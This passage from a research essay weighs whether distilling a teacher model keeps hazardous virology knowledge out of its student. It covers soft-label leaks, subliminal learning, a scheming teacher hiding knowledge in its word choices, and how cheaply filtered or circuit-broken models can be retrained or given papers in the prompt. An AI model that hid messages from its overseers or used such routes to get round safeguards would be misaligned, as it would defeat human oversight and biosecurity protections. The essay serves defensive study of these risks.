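The second premise is that the student learns only what the teacher shows it. This fails most simply when the teacher answers questions it should have refused, or when the student starts from a model that already contains virology knowledge. Even if a developer avoids both problems, the teacher's harmless outputs might still pass on hazardous knowledge, because they come from the same weights that store its virology knowledge.

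### The teacher's second choice

In the online discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Addie Foote gave a simple example of a leak. A company has two data centres, and the developer wants the student to learn about only one of them. Say that the public one is in Leeds and the secret one is in Cardiff. The developer deletes every sentence about Cardiff but keeps "The company's data centre is in Leeds". When the teacher predicts the last word of this sentence, it might give Leeds 55% and Cardiff 40%, because it has learned about both sites. A student trained to match these probabilities learns about the Cardiff site, even though the sentence doesn't mention it.

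The loss function pushes the student towards the secret. If the student initially gives Cardiff a probability of 0.1%, that word alone adds 0.40 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.001), or about 2.4, to the divergence, and the student can shrink this term only by giving Cardiff a higher probability. A filter that checks the document will find nothing wrong with it. Foote points out that checking the teacher's most likely word doesn't help either, since that word is Leeds.

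Refusal training doesn't prevent this, because the sentence contains no question to refuse. A textbook sentence about a harmless laboratory method could reveal a hazardous alternative in the same way. However, short facts probably leak more easily than long procedures. One word can reveal a location, but a procedure takes hundreds of words, and the teacher predicts the later steps only when the text already contains the earlier ones, which harmless documents lack.

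If the teacher writes the text itself, it will name Cardiff in about 40% of its samples. A filter might catch the secret in those samples because it is stated explicitly.

Foote thinks a leak of this kind explains her team's preliminary result with children's stories. Removing Korean from the training text worked much better, presumably because the teacher is unlikely to predict Korean words in an English sentence. If she is right, the leak is larger when the withheld subject is more similar to the permitted ones.

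Fabien Roger was less worried about the teacher's predictions on harmless text. He expected a teacher prepared with RMU, one of the three unlearning methods, to differ from the original model almost entirely on text it recognised as harmful. Deleting that text would then work about as well as unlearning. He was only about 60% sure, and Foote said her team hadn't tested this.

### Recovering data the student never saw

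In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested whether soft labels can reveal facts that have no rule linking them to the training examples. They assigned labels to inputs at random, so the teacher had to memorise them. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of the inputs and tested it on the rest.

In a test with GPT-2, an early language model, the teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time.

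| Share of the sequences the student trained on | Student's accuracy on the others |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

A simpler model shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher has one weight for each of 1,600 input features and computes a single score, z = w · x, whose sign decides between two classes. Each score gives a linear equation in the unknown weights, so 1,600 examples with their scores are enough to solve for every weight. Such a teacher can memorise the classes of up to about 3,200 random examples. If it has memorised 2,500 and the student sees the scores for 2,000 of them, the student can calculate the teacher's weights exactly and use them to classify the other 500 correctly. Class labels would be much less informative, because they give only the sign of each score.

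Behrens and Zdeborová also used a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as a teacher. It had memorised 3,830 of 12,769 sums in a form of clock arithmetic without learning the general rule. Some of its students correctly answered all the memorised sums that had been held out of their training, but did about as badly as the teacher on sums it had not memorised. Since neither the teacher nor these students had learned the rule, the students must have recovered what the teacher had memorised.

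The GPT-2 result is the closest to a real language model, but it has several limitations. Teacher and student had the same architecture, both started from pretrained weights, and no student recovered all of the teacher's knowledge. The soft labels were produced at a temperature of 20, which preserves far more information about unlikely answers than the temperature of 1 that Busbridge and colleagues found best for language models. At very low temperatures, the labels contain little more than the top answer, and the leak disappears. The proposed student is also smaller than its teacher, so it has less capacity to copy everything.

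Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, found a similar leak with exam questions. They trained a teacher on the answers to GPQA Diamond, an advanced science benchmark, then trained a student to match the teacher's soft labels on a separate set of medical questions. A very small student based on BERT, a 2018 language model, scored 73.9% on GPQA. Without the teacher's labels it scored 25.8%, no better than guessing. With the labels, it still scored 50% when the researchers replaced every answer option in the medical questions with the same meaningless string.

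The BERT student's score depended on the subject of its training questions. On a second benchmark of general academic questions, it scored 62.3% after training on medical questions and 47.1% after training on English reading comprehension. The medical questions were closer in subject to the benchmark, so the gap fits Foote's explanation.

More modern students may have gained much less. Llama models with one or three billion parameters scored between 30% and 39% on GPQA, but Mansurov, Sakip and Aji give no score for the same models without the teacher, so the gain can't be calculated. The teachers had also been trained on a single benchmark, which is an extreme case.

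### How much memorised text gets through

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result from larger models. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million web documents, then distilled it into a student with 1.4 billion. They counted a document as memorised if a model given its first 50 tokens reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 1,955 documents that a model of the student's size didn't memorise in ordinary training. The student inherited only 18 of them (0.9%), despite training on the same documents.

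When the student trained on text that the teacher wrote, the number rose to 50, about 2.7 times as many. In that experiment, the researchers gave the teacher the beginning of each document and asked it to continue, so it wrote out some passages it had memorised. A developer following the proposal would avoid prompting the teacher with virology papers, so the result is weaker evidence against text-only distillation than it seems. It does show that text is an effective way to pass on a fact once the teacher has written it down, so keeping hazardous knowledge from a text-only student depends heavily on how well the developer screens the text.

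The test also counts only exact copying, so a student that can restate a document's substance in different words would pass it. This matters for virology because the substance can be hazardous however it is worded.

### Subliminal learning

A trait can also leak from teacher to student through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which is called subliminal learning. In a 2025 study, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

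Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation that depends on the two models starting from the same weights, according to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. A simplified version goes as follows. Both models start at weights θ₀, and a little fine-tuning moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. On any input x, their outputs then differ by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

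Δ · ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = η‖J(x)Δ‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student opposite to the teacher's fine-tuning, on any input. Training on numbers can therefore move the student towards a preference for owls. If the two models start from different weights, the same matrix no longer describes both of them and the guarantee no longer holds. In the original experiments, the preference didn't pass between different base models.

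Later work has found that a shared start helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many students, mostly from Pythia, a family of small research models, on number sequences from teachers that favoured an animal. They counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had learned from an unbiased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
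|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between larger models. A Qwen teacher that favored cats wrote a million number sequences. A student from the same model named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a possible reason. It traces the effect to a direction in a model's internal activations that brings out the trait. Each model's direction was more useful for predicting its own text than the other model's, so part of the signal seems to be model-specific.

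Preferences seem to pass between different models more easily through ordinary prose and soft labels. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text. In their own tests, students learned from soft labels on text the students had written, and a preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Some of that transfer resembles the data-centre leak. When Tang and colleagues removed the names of animals from the loss, so that the student no longer trained on the teacher's probabilities for them, almost none of the preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Some still passed when the teacher and student were the same model. A developer could try removing virology terms from the loss too, but this would be much harder, because most of the relevant words and word pieces also appear in ordinary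 biology.

Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the size of the LoRA addition and vanished when they trained all of the model's weights. That would favor the proposal, which trains every weight of a new student. But Tang and colleagues saw transfer when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so a developer shouldn't rely on full training to prevent it.

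A randomly initialised student may be hard to influence at first. In Tang and colleagues' soft-label experiments, students that had completed 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps acquired almost no preference from a fully trained teacher, while students further into training did acquire one. This protection is temporary, because the proposal's student keeps learning from the teacher long after that stage.

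### Whether hidden signals can carry knowledge

A love of owls is a disposition toward something the student already knows about, whereas learning virology would require information it doesn't have. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a student can gain new information in *Beyond Owls*. They created a small neural network with random weights, which no student could have seen before, and fine-tuned a teacher to predict its outputs. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this.

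The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general questions. Dubiński and colleagues removed digits and words related to the task from these outputs, then trained students from the same base model on them. They scored each model with R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the model could predict.

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student trained on soft labels | 0.38 |
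| Simple linear formula fitted to the task's own examples | 0.27 |
| Student trained on text | 0.00 |

The soft-label student learned part of a completely new function from unrelated text. This is the best evidence that subliminal learning can pass on more than a disposition. The text-only student learned to answer with four whole numbers, as the task required, but the numbers were useless.

Training on text worked better for an ability that the student already had in a weak form. When a teacher could count the letters in a phrase, training a student on its answers to unrelated questions raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with a student from a different model family, which scored 9.5%, about the same as a control student at 9.3%. The student from the other family could learn to count letters when they trained it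 on the task directly, so the different starting model seems to have blocked the transfer.

These results are fairly encouraging for a student that starts from random weights and trains only on the teacher's text. Such a student has no knowledge of virology that a hidden signal could strengthen, and it doesn't share the teacher's starting point. But few tests have used new information, and none of those involved a body of facts. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues found a small gain on a science benchmark after training students on text, but those students could already answer some of the questions.

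Keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens may not stop memorised facts from leaking. Behrens and Zdeborová suspected it might, because deleting the smallest values from their soft labels hurt the students' accuracy. But in later experiments, Dubiński and colleagues kept only the top 32 tokens and still passed on the random function, and Tang and colleagues saw preferences transfer most strongly with the top 5 to 30.

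### Working it out from permitted answers

A student could also infer what the teacher withheld. Suppose a teacher refuses to give recipes but will write shopping lists and answer questions about kitchen equipment. A capable student could work out from the lists that a soufflé needs eggs, butter and milk, and from the answers about equipment that making one involves beating eggs and using an oven. It would still have to guess the quantities, temperature and timing.

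BioTIER's rule for the general public lets everyone learn immunology, biochemistry and epidemiology, and the teacher would explain these subjects well. Bruce Lee argues that harmful abilities often come from unexpected combinations of harmless knowledge, which a developer can't easily spot by examining documents one at a time. Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that training open models on a safeguarded model's outputs can still raise their harmful ability in chemistry. They leave open whether this also happens in subjects that depend more on knowledge, such as biology.

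The main reason to doubt that a student could infer the missing knowledge is that much of practical virology consists of facts discovered by experiment. General reasoning can suggest several ways to fix a failed laboratory procedure, but only experience shows which works. A student that had to infer everything should therefore do worse on the practical questions of the VCT than on the theory in WMDP-Bio. This argument is less reassuring as students get better at reasoning.

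Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, suggests that a student might learn the teacher's reasoning even when the teacher never wrote it down. In his example, a student's training data omits all information about AI, but the student infers facts about AI systems from how the teacher approaches its tasks. Similarly, a teacher's public health advice may reflect its knowledge of dangerous viruses through the risks it emphasizes and the precautions it prioritizes. Removing hazardous passages from the training data wouldn't remove that pattern.

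One participant in the online discussion of Lee's paper argued that a model forced to rediscover a subject would at least need longer and more explicit reasoning, which a company could monitor. That helps with a closed model, but the company can't monitor an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer.

A developer could roughly estimate how much a student model infers by testing it twice, once letting it reason first and once allowing only the answer. A student that succeeds only when it can reason at length is probably working the answers out, whereas correct immediate answers make it more likely that the knowledge leaked into its weights. If the student infers too much, the developer could have the teacher refuse more of the surrounding biology, but that would make the student less useful to doctors and people studying biology.

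### A teacher that hides knowledge on purpose

Greenblatt also warns that a scheming teacher, meaning one that secretly pursues aims its developer doesn't share, might encode knowledge in its answers through innocent-looking choices, such as which of two equally good words to use.

The teacher's output could hold a long hidden message. If the teacher makes one such choice per sentence, each sentence can hold one bit. A trillion tokens, at 25 tokens per sentence, make 40 billion sentences, which could hold 5 gigabytes, or roughly 5,000 books of plain text.

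Getting the student to decode the message would be much harder. Training teaches the student to predict the next token, so it would learn the teacher's word choices but not necessarily their hidden meaning. The teacher would need a code that ordinary training turns into usable knowledge in a student whose weights it has never seen. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji suggest investigating whether a teacher could pass on exam answers in a simple cipher that its student learns to decode.

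The closest experiment is probably by Dubiński and colleagues, who trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on as many as 17% of such prompts and never on the others. This shows that a hidden rule can survive in data that looks harmless. But the transfer took millions of sequences, the student started from the same model as the teacher, and the researchers had selected the sequences most characteristic of the teacher. The teacher also wasn't deliberately transmitting the rule. A teacher that did so might transmit more, but it would first need a goal that involved the student learning virology.

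Greenblatt suggests questioning the student at intervals during training. If the student wasn't scheming from the start, it may understand the hidden material for a while before it becomes inclined to lie about it. He developed the idea for finding sabotage in a teacher's work but thinks it could in principle reveal hidden knowledge too. The student could still honestly give a wrong answer, for instance by saying what a human reader would make of the text. For virology, the developer can also run the VCT and WMDP-Bio on copies of the student saved throughout training and investigate any sudden rise in scores.

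The developer could also have a trusted model reword the teacher's answers. This would disrupt a code that depends on the answers' exact wording, but not one that depends on their meaning. Tang and colleagues cite a finding by Andrew Draganov and colleagues that poisoned data can survive defences of this general kind, so rewording may not be enough.

### Which routes to worry about first

The table ranks the routes by how strong the evidence is that they could carry knowledge, as opposed to preferences, to the student.

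| Rank | Route | Evidence | Effect of training on text only | Effect of a different starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The teacher's probabilities | several experiments, mostly with small models or artificial tasks | large: the student sees only what the teacher writes | small: the leak doesn't need a shared start |
| 2 | Inference from permitted answers | one result in chemistry, and a plausible argument | none | none |
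| 3 | Subliminal learning | strong for preferences, limited for new knowledge | large for new knowledge, smaller for existing abilities | large, though some preferences still pass |
| 4 | Deliberate encoding | argument only | some: the teacher has to hide the message in its words | some: the teacher knows less about how the student will learn |

Ranking inference above subliminal learning is a judgement call. Researchers have studied subliminal learning far more thoroughly, but its effect is strong when the student and teacher share a starting point, and in this proposal they don't. Inference doesn't require a shared starting point, and neither precaution reduces it.

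If the developer trains a new student from scratch, it can give the student a different starting point from the teacher's with almost no extra effort, by choosing fresh random weights. The same applies if it begins with a model trained on filtered data, which might share the teacher's initial weights if the same company built both. In the Pythia experiments, a shared initialisation made transfer noticeably stronger even when the order of the training data differed.

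Training on text alone costs more than using soft labels, but a developer can limit the added cost by doing it only for biology and medicine. Soft labels are less risky in programming and mathematics, where the teacher's second-choice token is much less likely to reveal a fact about viruses.

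## Whether the missing knowledge can be put back after release

Suppose no advanced virology knowledge leaks into the student before the developer publishes it. The fourth premise is that restoring this knowledge is hard. That is true up to a point if someone has to retrain the student on virology texts, but mostly false if they can supply the texts in the prompt.

### Why ignorance should be harder to undo than refusal

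If a model that knows 10,000 recipes but has learned to refuse requests for them is trained on 100 of those recipes, it mainly learns to stop refusing, and it will then give out the other 9,900 as well. A model that has never seen a recipe learns the same 100 from that training, along with some general sense of how cooking works. To bring it level with the first model, the user has to find the other 9,900.

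Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, describe fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. According to EleutherAI, researchers can consistently undo existing safeguards for open-weight models, such as refusal training and unlearning, within several hundred steps of further training, and sometimes far fewer.

The recipe example overstates the difference in one respect, because the facts of a science are connected. The student would already know chemistry, genetics and immunology, which would make virology easier to learn.

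### What to count

Researchers can report the number of training steps and tokens, the compute and the final score for a relearning test. Steps are the easiest to misread because the number of tokens per step varies between studies. One step covered about 16,000 tokens in Lee and colleagues' language experiment, about 30,000 in EleutherAI's tests and about 262,000 in a study of protein models described below.

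The number of tokens measures how much text the user needs. It also determines the compute for a given model size, since training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, by the approximation given earlier. The final score is most informative when compared with that of an unfiltered twin, a model of the same design whose training data included the hazardous subject. Full recovery then means reaching the twin's score.

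None of these numbers includes the cost of finding suitable text, which may be larger than the cost of the training.

### Filtering the data for a model with 6.9 billion parameters

*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence on language models that never learned the hazardous material. EleutherAI carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released it in August 2025, and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

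The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, which a language model extracted from scientific papers that the WMDP team had labelled as containing proxy knowledge. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms passes immediately. Around 92% of the documents in the main training set passed this way, and searching for terms takes almost no compute. The second stage is a small classifier that reads the remaining documents and removes those it classifies as hazardous. EleutherAI trained it on about 198,000 documents. Some were papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, so that the classifier would recognise the subject outside scientific journals.

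Building and running the full filtering pipeline took 0.83% as much compute as training one model. EleutherAI then trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with the same design and settings, so any difference in their scores should come from the filtering.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio benchmark, without any knowledge of biology, so EleutherAI used two subsets to measure that difference. The first has 868 multiple-choice questions and leaves out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second, which the table calls the completion version, has 1,076 questions and hides the options from the model. The testers instead compare the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer. Guessing scores about 25% on either subset.

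| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, completion | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

On the completion version, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. On multiple choice they keep at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because they have learned general tricks for this kind of test. Their general scores barely change, even though the blocklist alone removed more than 8% of the documents, many of them harmless. EleutherAI concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little data than too much.

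The models were weak, however. EleutherAI stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, so there wasn't much hazardous knowledge for the filter to keep out. The same filter might let more through to a model that learns more from each document.

### Retraining the filtered models

EleutherAI next tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. It trained for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from papers the WMDP team had collected on the subject, including the sources of the benchmark's questions. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model after training.

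For comparison, EleutherAI further trained the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes hazardous text. That model returned to its old scores after a small amount of retraining, and EleutherAI reports that filtering is more than ten times as resistant. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

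EleutherAI claims that its models resist tampering, but not that they would withstand unlimited training on good data. It retrained them for more steps and on more examples than any related study it compared itself with, but this still used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the models' original training. EleutherAI points out that somebody who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

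Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of EleutherAI's retraining runs would cost about $50, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The second estimate is probably too low for a full reversal, because the filtered models hadn't caught up with the unfiltered ones when the runs ended. But even ten times as much training would cost only about $500 at the same prices, so the cost of computing power won't stop many people.

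The text needed for retraining may be harder to get. The WMDP paper reports spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and EleutherAI suggests that a good retraining set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. EleutherAI also expects hazardous material to be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy, though it notes that the link between the effort put into such a dataset and its effect is poorly understood. This argument seems weaker for theory, much of which is in published papers, than for practical experience, which the VCT tests and which people often never write down. The cost also has to be paid only once, because whoever restores the knowledge can publish the new weights for everyone else to use for free.

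### How much depends on the completeness of the removal

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, got a less favourable result for ordinary filtering. They trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep out medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed whole documents that a classifier had marked as medical from one group's training data, and only the individual medical tokens from another's.

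They then trained the filtered models on medical text until they predicted it as well as a matching unfiltered model, and did the same with a model treated with RMU, one of the unlearning methods described earlier. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with whole documents removed from its training data needed only about 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model, while the model with individual tokens removed needed 13 times as many.

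The factor of 1.5 is far below EleutherAI's factor of more than ten, although both teams removed whole documents. The studies used different subjects, measures and unlearning methods, so the gap may have several causes. One plausible cause is that many kinds of documents mention medicine in passing, and a filter that judges whole documents leaves many of these passages in. EleutherAI also deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed documents against false alarms.

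If leftover knowledge explains the gap, the few hazardous answers a refusing teacher still gives may matter more than their share of the training data suggests. They could leave the student with enough vocabulary and basic ideas to relearn the subject quickly.

The amount of training needed also depends on how recovery is measured, because a model picks up a field's style and vocabulary much more easily than its facts. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens to catch up at predicting medical papers. EleutherAI used some three thousand times as many without restoring its models' scores on questions.

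### What carries over to a distilled student

The basic reason for EleutherAI's result is that a filtered model has to learn the missing knowledge from the new training data. The same is true of a student that starts from random weights and never trains on the subject. EleutherAI notes that Lee and colleagues reached similar conclusions in much smaller tests with distilled students. A well-made student might therefore resist about as much retraining as a filtered model, but nobody has tested this at EleutherAI's scale.

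Other researchers have found that filtering out toxic text sometimes makes models easier to manipulate. EleutherAI hypothesizes that withholding scientific facts works better, because they are specific and come from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can be toxic without any precise knowledge. By that reasoning, a developer can usefully withhold virology, whichever method they use to leave it out.

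Several differences could make the student easier to retrain:

- EleutherAI's blocklist removed a good deal of harmless biology along with the hazardous material. A teacher following BioTIER's rule would pass much of that harmless biology on, so the student would start closer to the missing subject.
- The student would be much more capable. EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored 45% on MMLU, against 79% for Mistral's 14-billion-parameter student. A more capable model can probably learn more from each new document.
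- EleutherAI's models had no training as chatbots or agents. The student would already know how to follow instructions and reason through a problem, so retraining would only have to supply the facts.

Having the teacher refuse, or leaving the subject out, looks better than having it write convincing false answers, which a developer might try in the hope that the student's mistaken beliefs would be hard to correct. EleutherAI tried something similar by mixing rewritten, inaccurate versions of the hazardous papers into the training data. The models seemed slightly slower to relearn, but EleutherAI found no compelling benefit over filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised the models' WMDP-Bio scores. EleutherAI suspects the false papers made the models more familiar with biological language and better at guessing. False answers could also mislead honest users.

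### Supplying the documents in the prompt

A user can supply the missing knowledge without retraining the model by giving it a document to read. To test this, EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert who hadn't seen the abstract and trivial for one who had. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

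A student that can read a paper on vaccine trials and answer questions about it can do the same with a paper on a dangerous virus. This is the main limit of relying on a model's ignorance as a safeguard. Distillation doesn't remove it, because the proposal tries to preserve the student's general ability to understand a text it is given.

Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when given an abstract that contained the answer. But retraining the models and then giving them the abstract defeated every combination of defenses that EleutherAI tried. Adding circuit breaking to the student would deter people who use the model as published, but it wouldn't stop those willing to retrain it.

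The limit is especially important for small models used as agents, which work through a task in steps and can use tools such as web search. Small models remember fewer facts, so people have more reason to give them a search tool, which can fill a gap in virology as easily as any other gap. An agent can also fetch documents even if its user doesn't know which ones to look for.

EleutherAI counters in a footnote that if the information is easy to find, a person can search for it directly, and the model adds little. This is convincing for single facts like those in the test, but less so for work that involves finding dozens of papers, noticing where they disagree and adapting their methods to a new problem. The open-book test doesn't measure such work, because each question came with the one abstract that answered it.

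Two things limit the danger. A small student may be worse than its teacher at reasoning over a long collection of papers, although this protection will weaken as small models improve. A search tool also can't find practical knowledge that nobody has written down, so a student with search is likely to recover more of what WMDP-Bio covers than of what the VCT covers. The developer should test the student with and without search, since a low score without search is weak evidence of what the student could do as an agent.

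The ability to use documents also benefits legitimate virologists, who could give the student the papers a project needs and get help from a model that would otherwise be useless for the job.

### A DNA model trained without viruses

Developers have also filtered the training data of biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Evo 2 is an open-weight DNA model whose training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

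Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well this worked with a set of measures called BioRiskEval. They retrained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on some viruses and tested it on related ones left out of the retraining. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each position. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

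| Ability tested | Retraining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the genome of a new species in a familiar genus | 50 steps, 0.72 GPU-hours | as good as on harmless sequences |
| Predicting a new genus, first virus family | 1,000 steps | perplexity about 20% lower, but still worse than on harmless sequences |
| Predicting a new genus, second virus family | 2,000 steps | no significant improvement |
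| Predicting the effects of mutations | 2,000 steps, 28.9 GPU-hours | correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 |

Recovery was very cheap for close relatives and difficult for distant ones. At $4 per GPU-hour, the first result cost about $3 and the last about $116.

Wei and colleagues also found signs of the excluded knowledge without retraining Evo 2. They fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activations to predict the effects of mutations. The predictions reached a correlation of 0.159, similar to those of a protein model whose developers hadn't filtered out viruses. They take this as evidence that Evo 2 had picked up the knowledge despite the filtering. However, the same method scored roughly two thirds as high with Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, so much of the result may come from the laboratory data used to fit the formula.

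The scores were also low in absolute terms. Wei, Siegel and Henderson write in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a correlation of around 0.2 is far too low for reliable misuse.

### Protein models of different sizes

Wei and colleagues had no version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data, so they couldn't tell exactly how much knowledge the filtering had removed or when retraining had restored it. Maiwald and colleagues trained pairs of models for this comparison, using the design of ESM-2, a family of protein models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In each pair, one model learned from all the data and the other from the same data without viral proteins and their close relatives.

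Filtering worked better in the larger models, worsening their predictions about viral proteins more while barely changing their performance on other proteins. But retraining on viral proteins restored nearly all the lost performance at every size. The table gives the compute each filtered model needed to match its unfiltered counterpart at predicting viral proteins. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. Maiwald and colleagues give the cost for the largest model, and the other costs are calculated at the same rate.

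| Parameters | Compute to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of retraining could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but the table only modestly supports this. The largest model uses about 4.1 times as much compute per token as the next largest, which is enough to explain the whole increase in cost between them, so it may not have needed any more data. If a model with 100 billion parameters needed 1.4 billion tokens, which was enough for every size in the study, retraining it would cost about $2,800 at the same rate.

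Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. Neither study is a good reason to expect that size alone will protect a student model.

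### Why the results differ, and what they mean for language models

EleutherAI's retraining runs took about 13 exaFLOPs each by the approximation given earlier, close to what the largest protein model needed. Only the protein model recovered, so the amount of compute can't explain the difference.

The data probably explains a lot of it. Public databases hold huge numbers of viral sequences in a standard format, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting them out of their estimate. Retraining on these sequences also trains the protein model directly on the skill that the tests measure, whereas a language model has to learn facts from prose and then use them to answer questions. The protein model's retraining also used at least 0.25% as many tokens as its original training, compared with 0.06% for EleutherAI's models.

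The exact costs for DNA and protein models are therefore a poor guide to the cost for a distilled language model. The pattern in Evo 2's recovery may be more relevant. Retraining on one species helped much more with its close relatives than with distant ones. If language models behave similarly, a student that has learned detailed laboratory methods for harmless viruses would need little extra training to apply them to dangerous ones. That would be a reason for the teacher to refuse to provide such methods for any virus, as BioTIER's rule for the general public largely does, even though this would hinder gene therapy and vaccine research.

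## Distillation compared with data filtering and removable modules

If a distilled student is only about as hard to retrain as a model trained on filtered data, a developer needs another reason to distil, because data filtering is simpler and EleutherAI has tested it on a far larger model than anyone has used to test distillation. Fabien Roger, Addie Foote and Bruce Lee debated this in the online discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They were considering teachers prepared by unlearning, but most of their points also apply to a teacher that refuses.

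### The teacher as a hidden classifier

Roger saw no conceptual difference between distilling an unlearned teacher and filtering the data. As he understands RMU, it makes a model produce noise when a text looks harmful and behave normally otherwise. To do this, the model has to recognise harmful text, so it contains a kind of classifier. Its student gets useless targets for the text that this classifier catches and normal targets for everything else. Roger thought a developer could get much the same result with an ordinary classifier:

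1. Label a small sample of text as hazardous or harmless.
2. Train a classifier on the sample.
3. Run the original teacher over the whole collection, and wherever the classifier finds hazardous text, skip it or replace the teacher's predictions with noise.

An unlearned teacher does save the developer from running two models. Roger suggested a less resource-intensive way to save that compute, by attaching a small classifier to the original teacher and having it reuse the teacher's calculations.

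Foote replied that the two methods differ on harmless text, where the original teacher's predictions can leak information about the forbidden subject, as in her example of the two data centres. Unlearning changes the teacher itself, so it may also change those predictions. In her view, distilling an unlearned teacher is like training a new model on filtered data, but distilling a knowledgeable teacher on filtered text is not.

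The disagreement is largely about how much unlearning changes a teacher's predictions on harmless text, which researchers could measure. Roger expected almost no change with RMU, in which case the unlearned teacher would leak as much as the original. Foote expected small changes that mattered a lot. Her team's preliminary experiments with children's stories don't settle the question because both methods did badly, and no later experiment comparing the two seems to have appeared.

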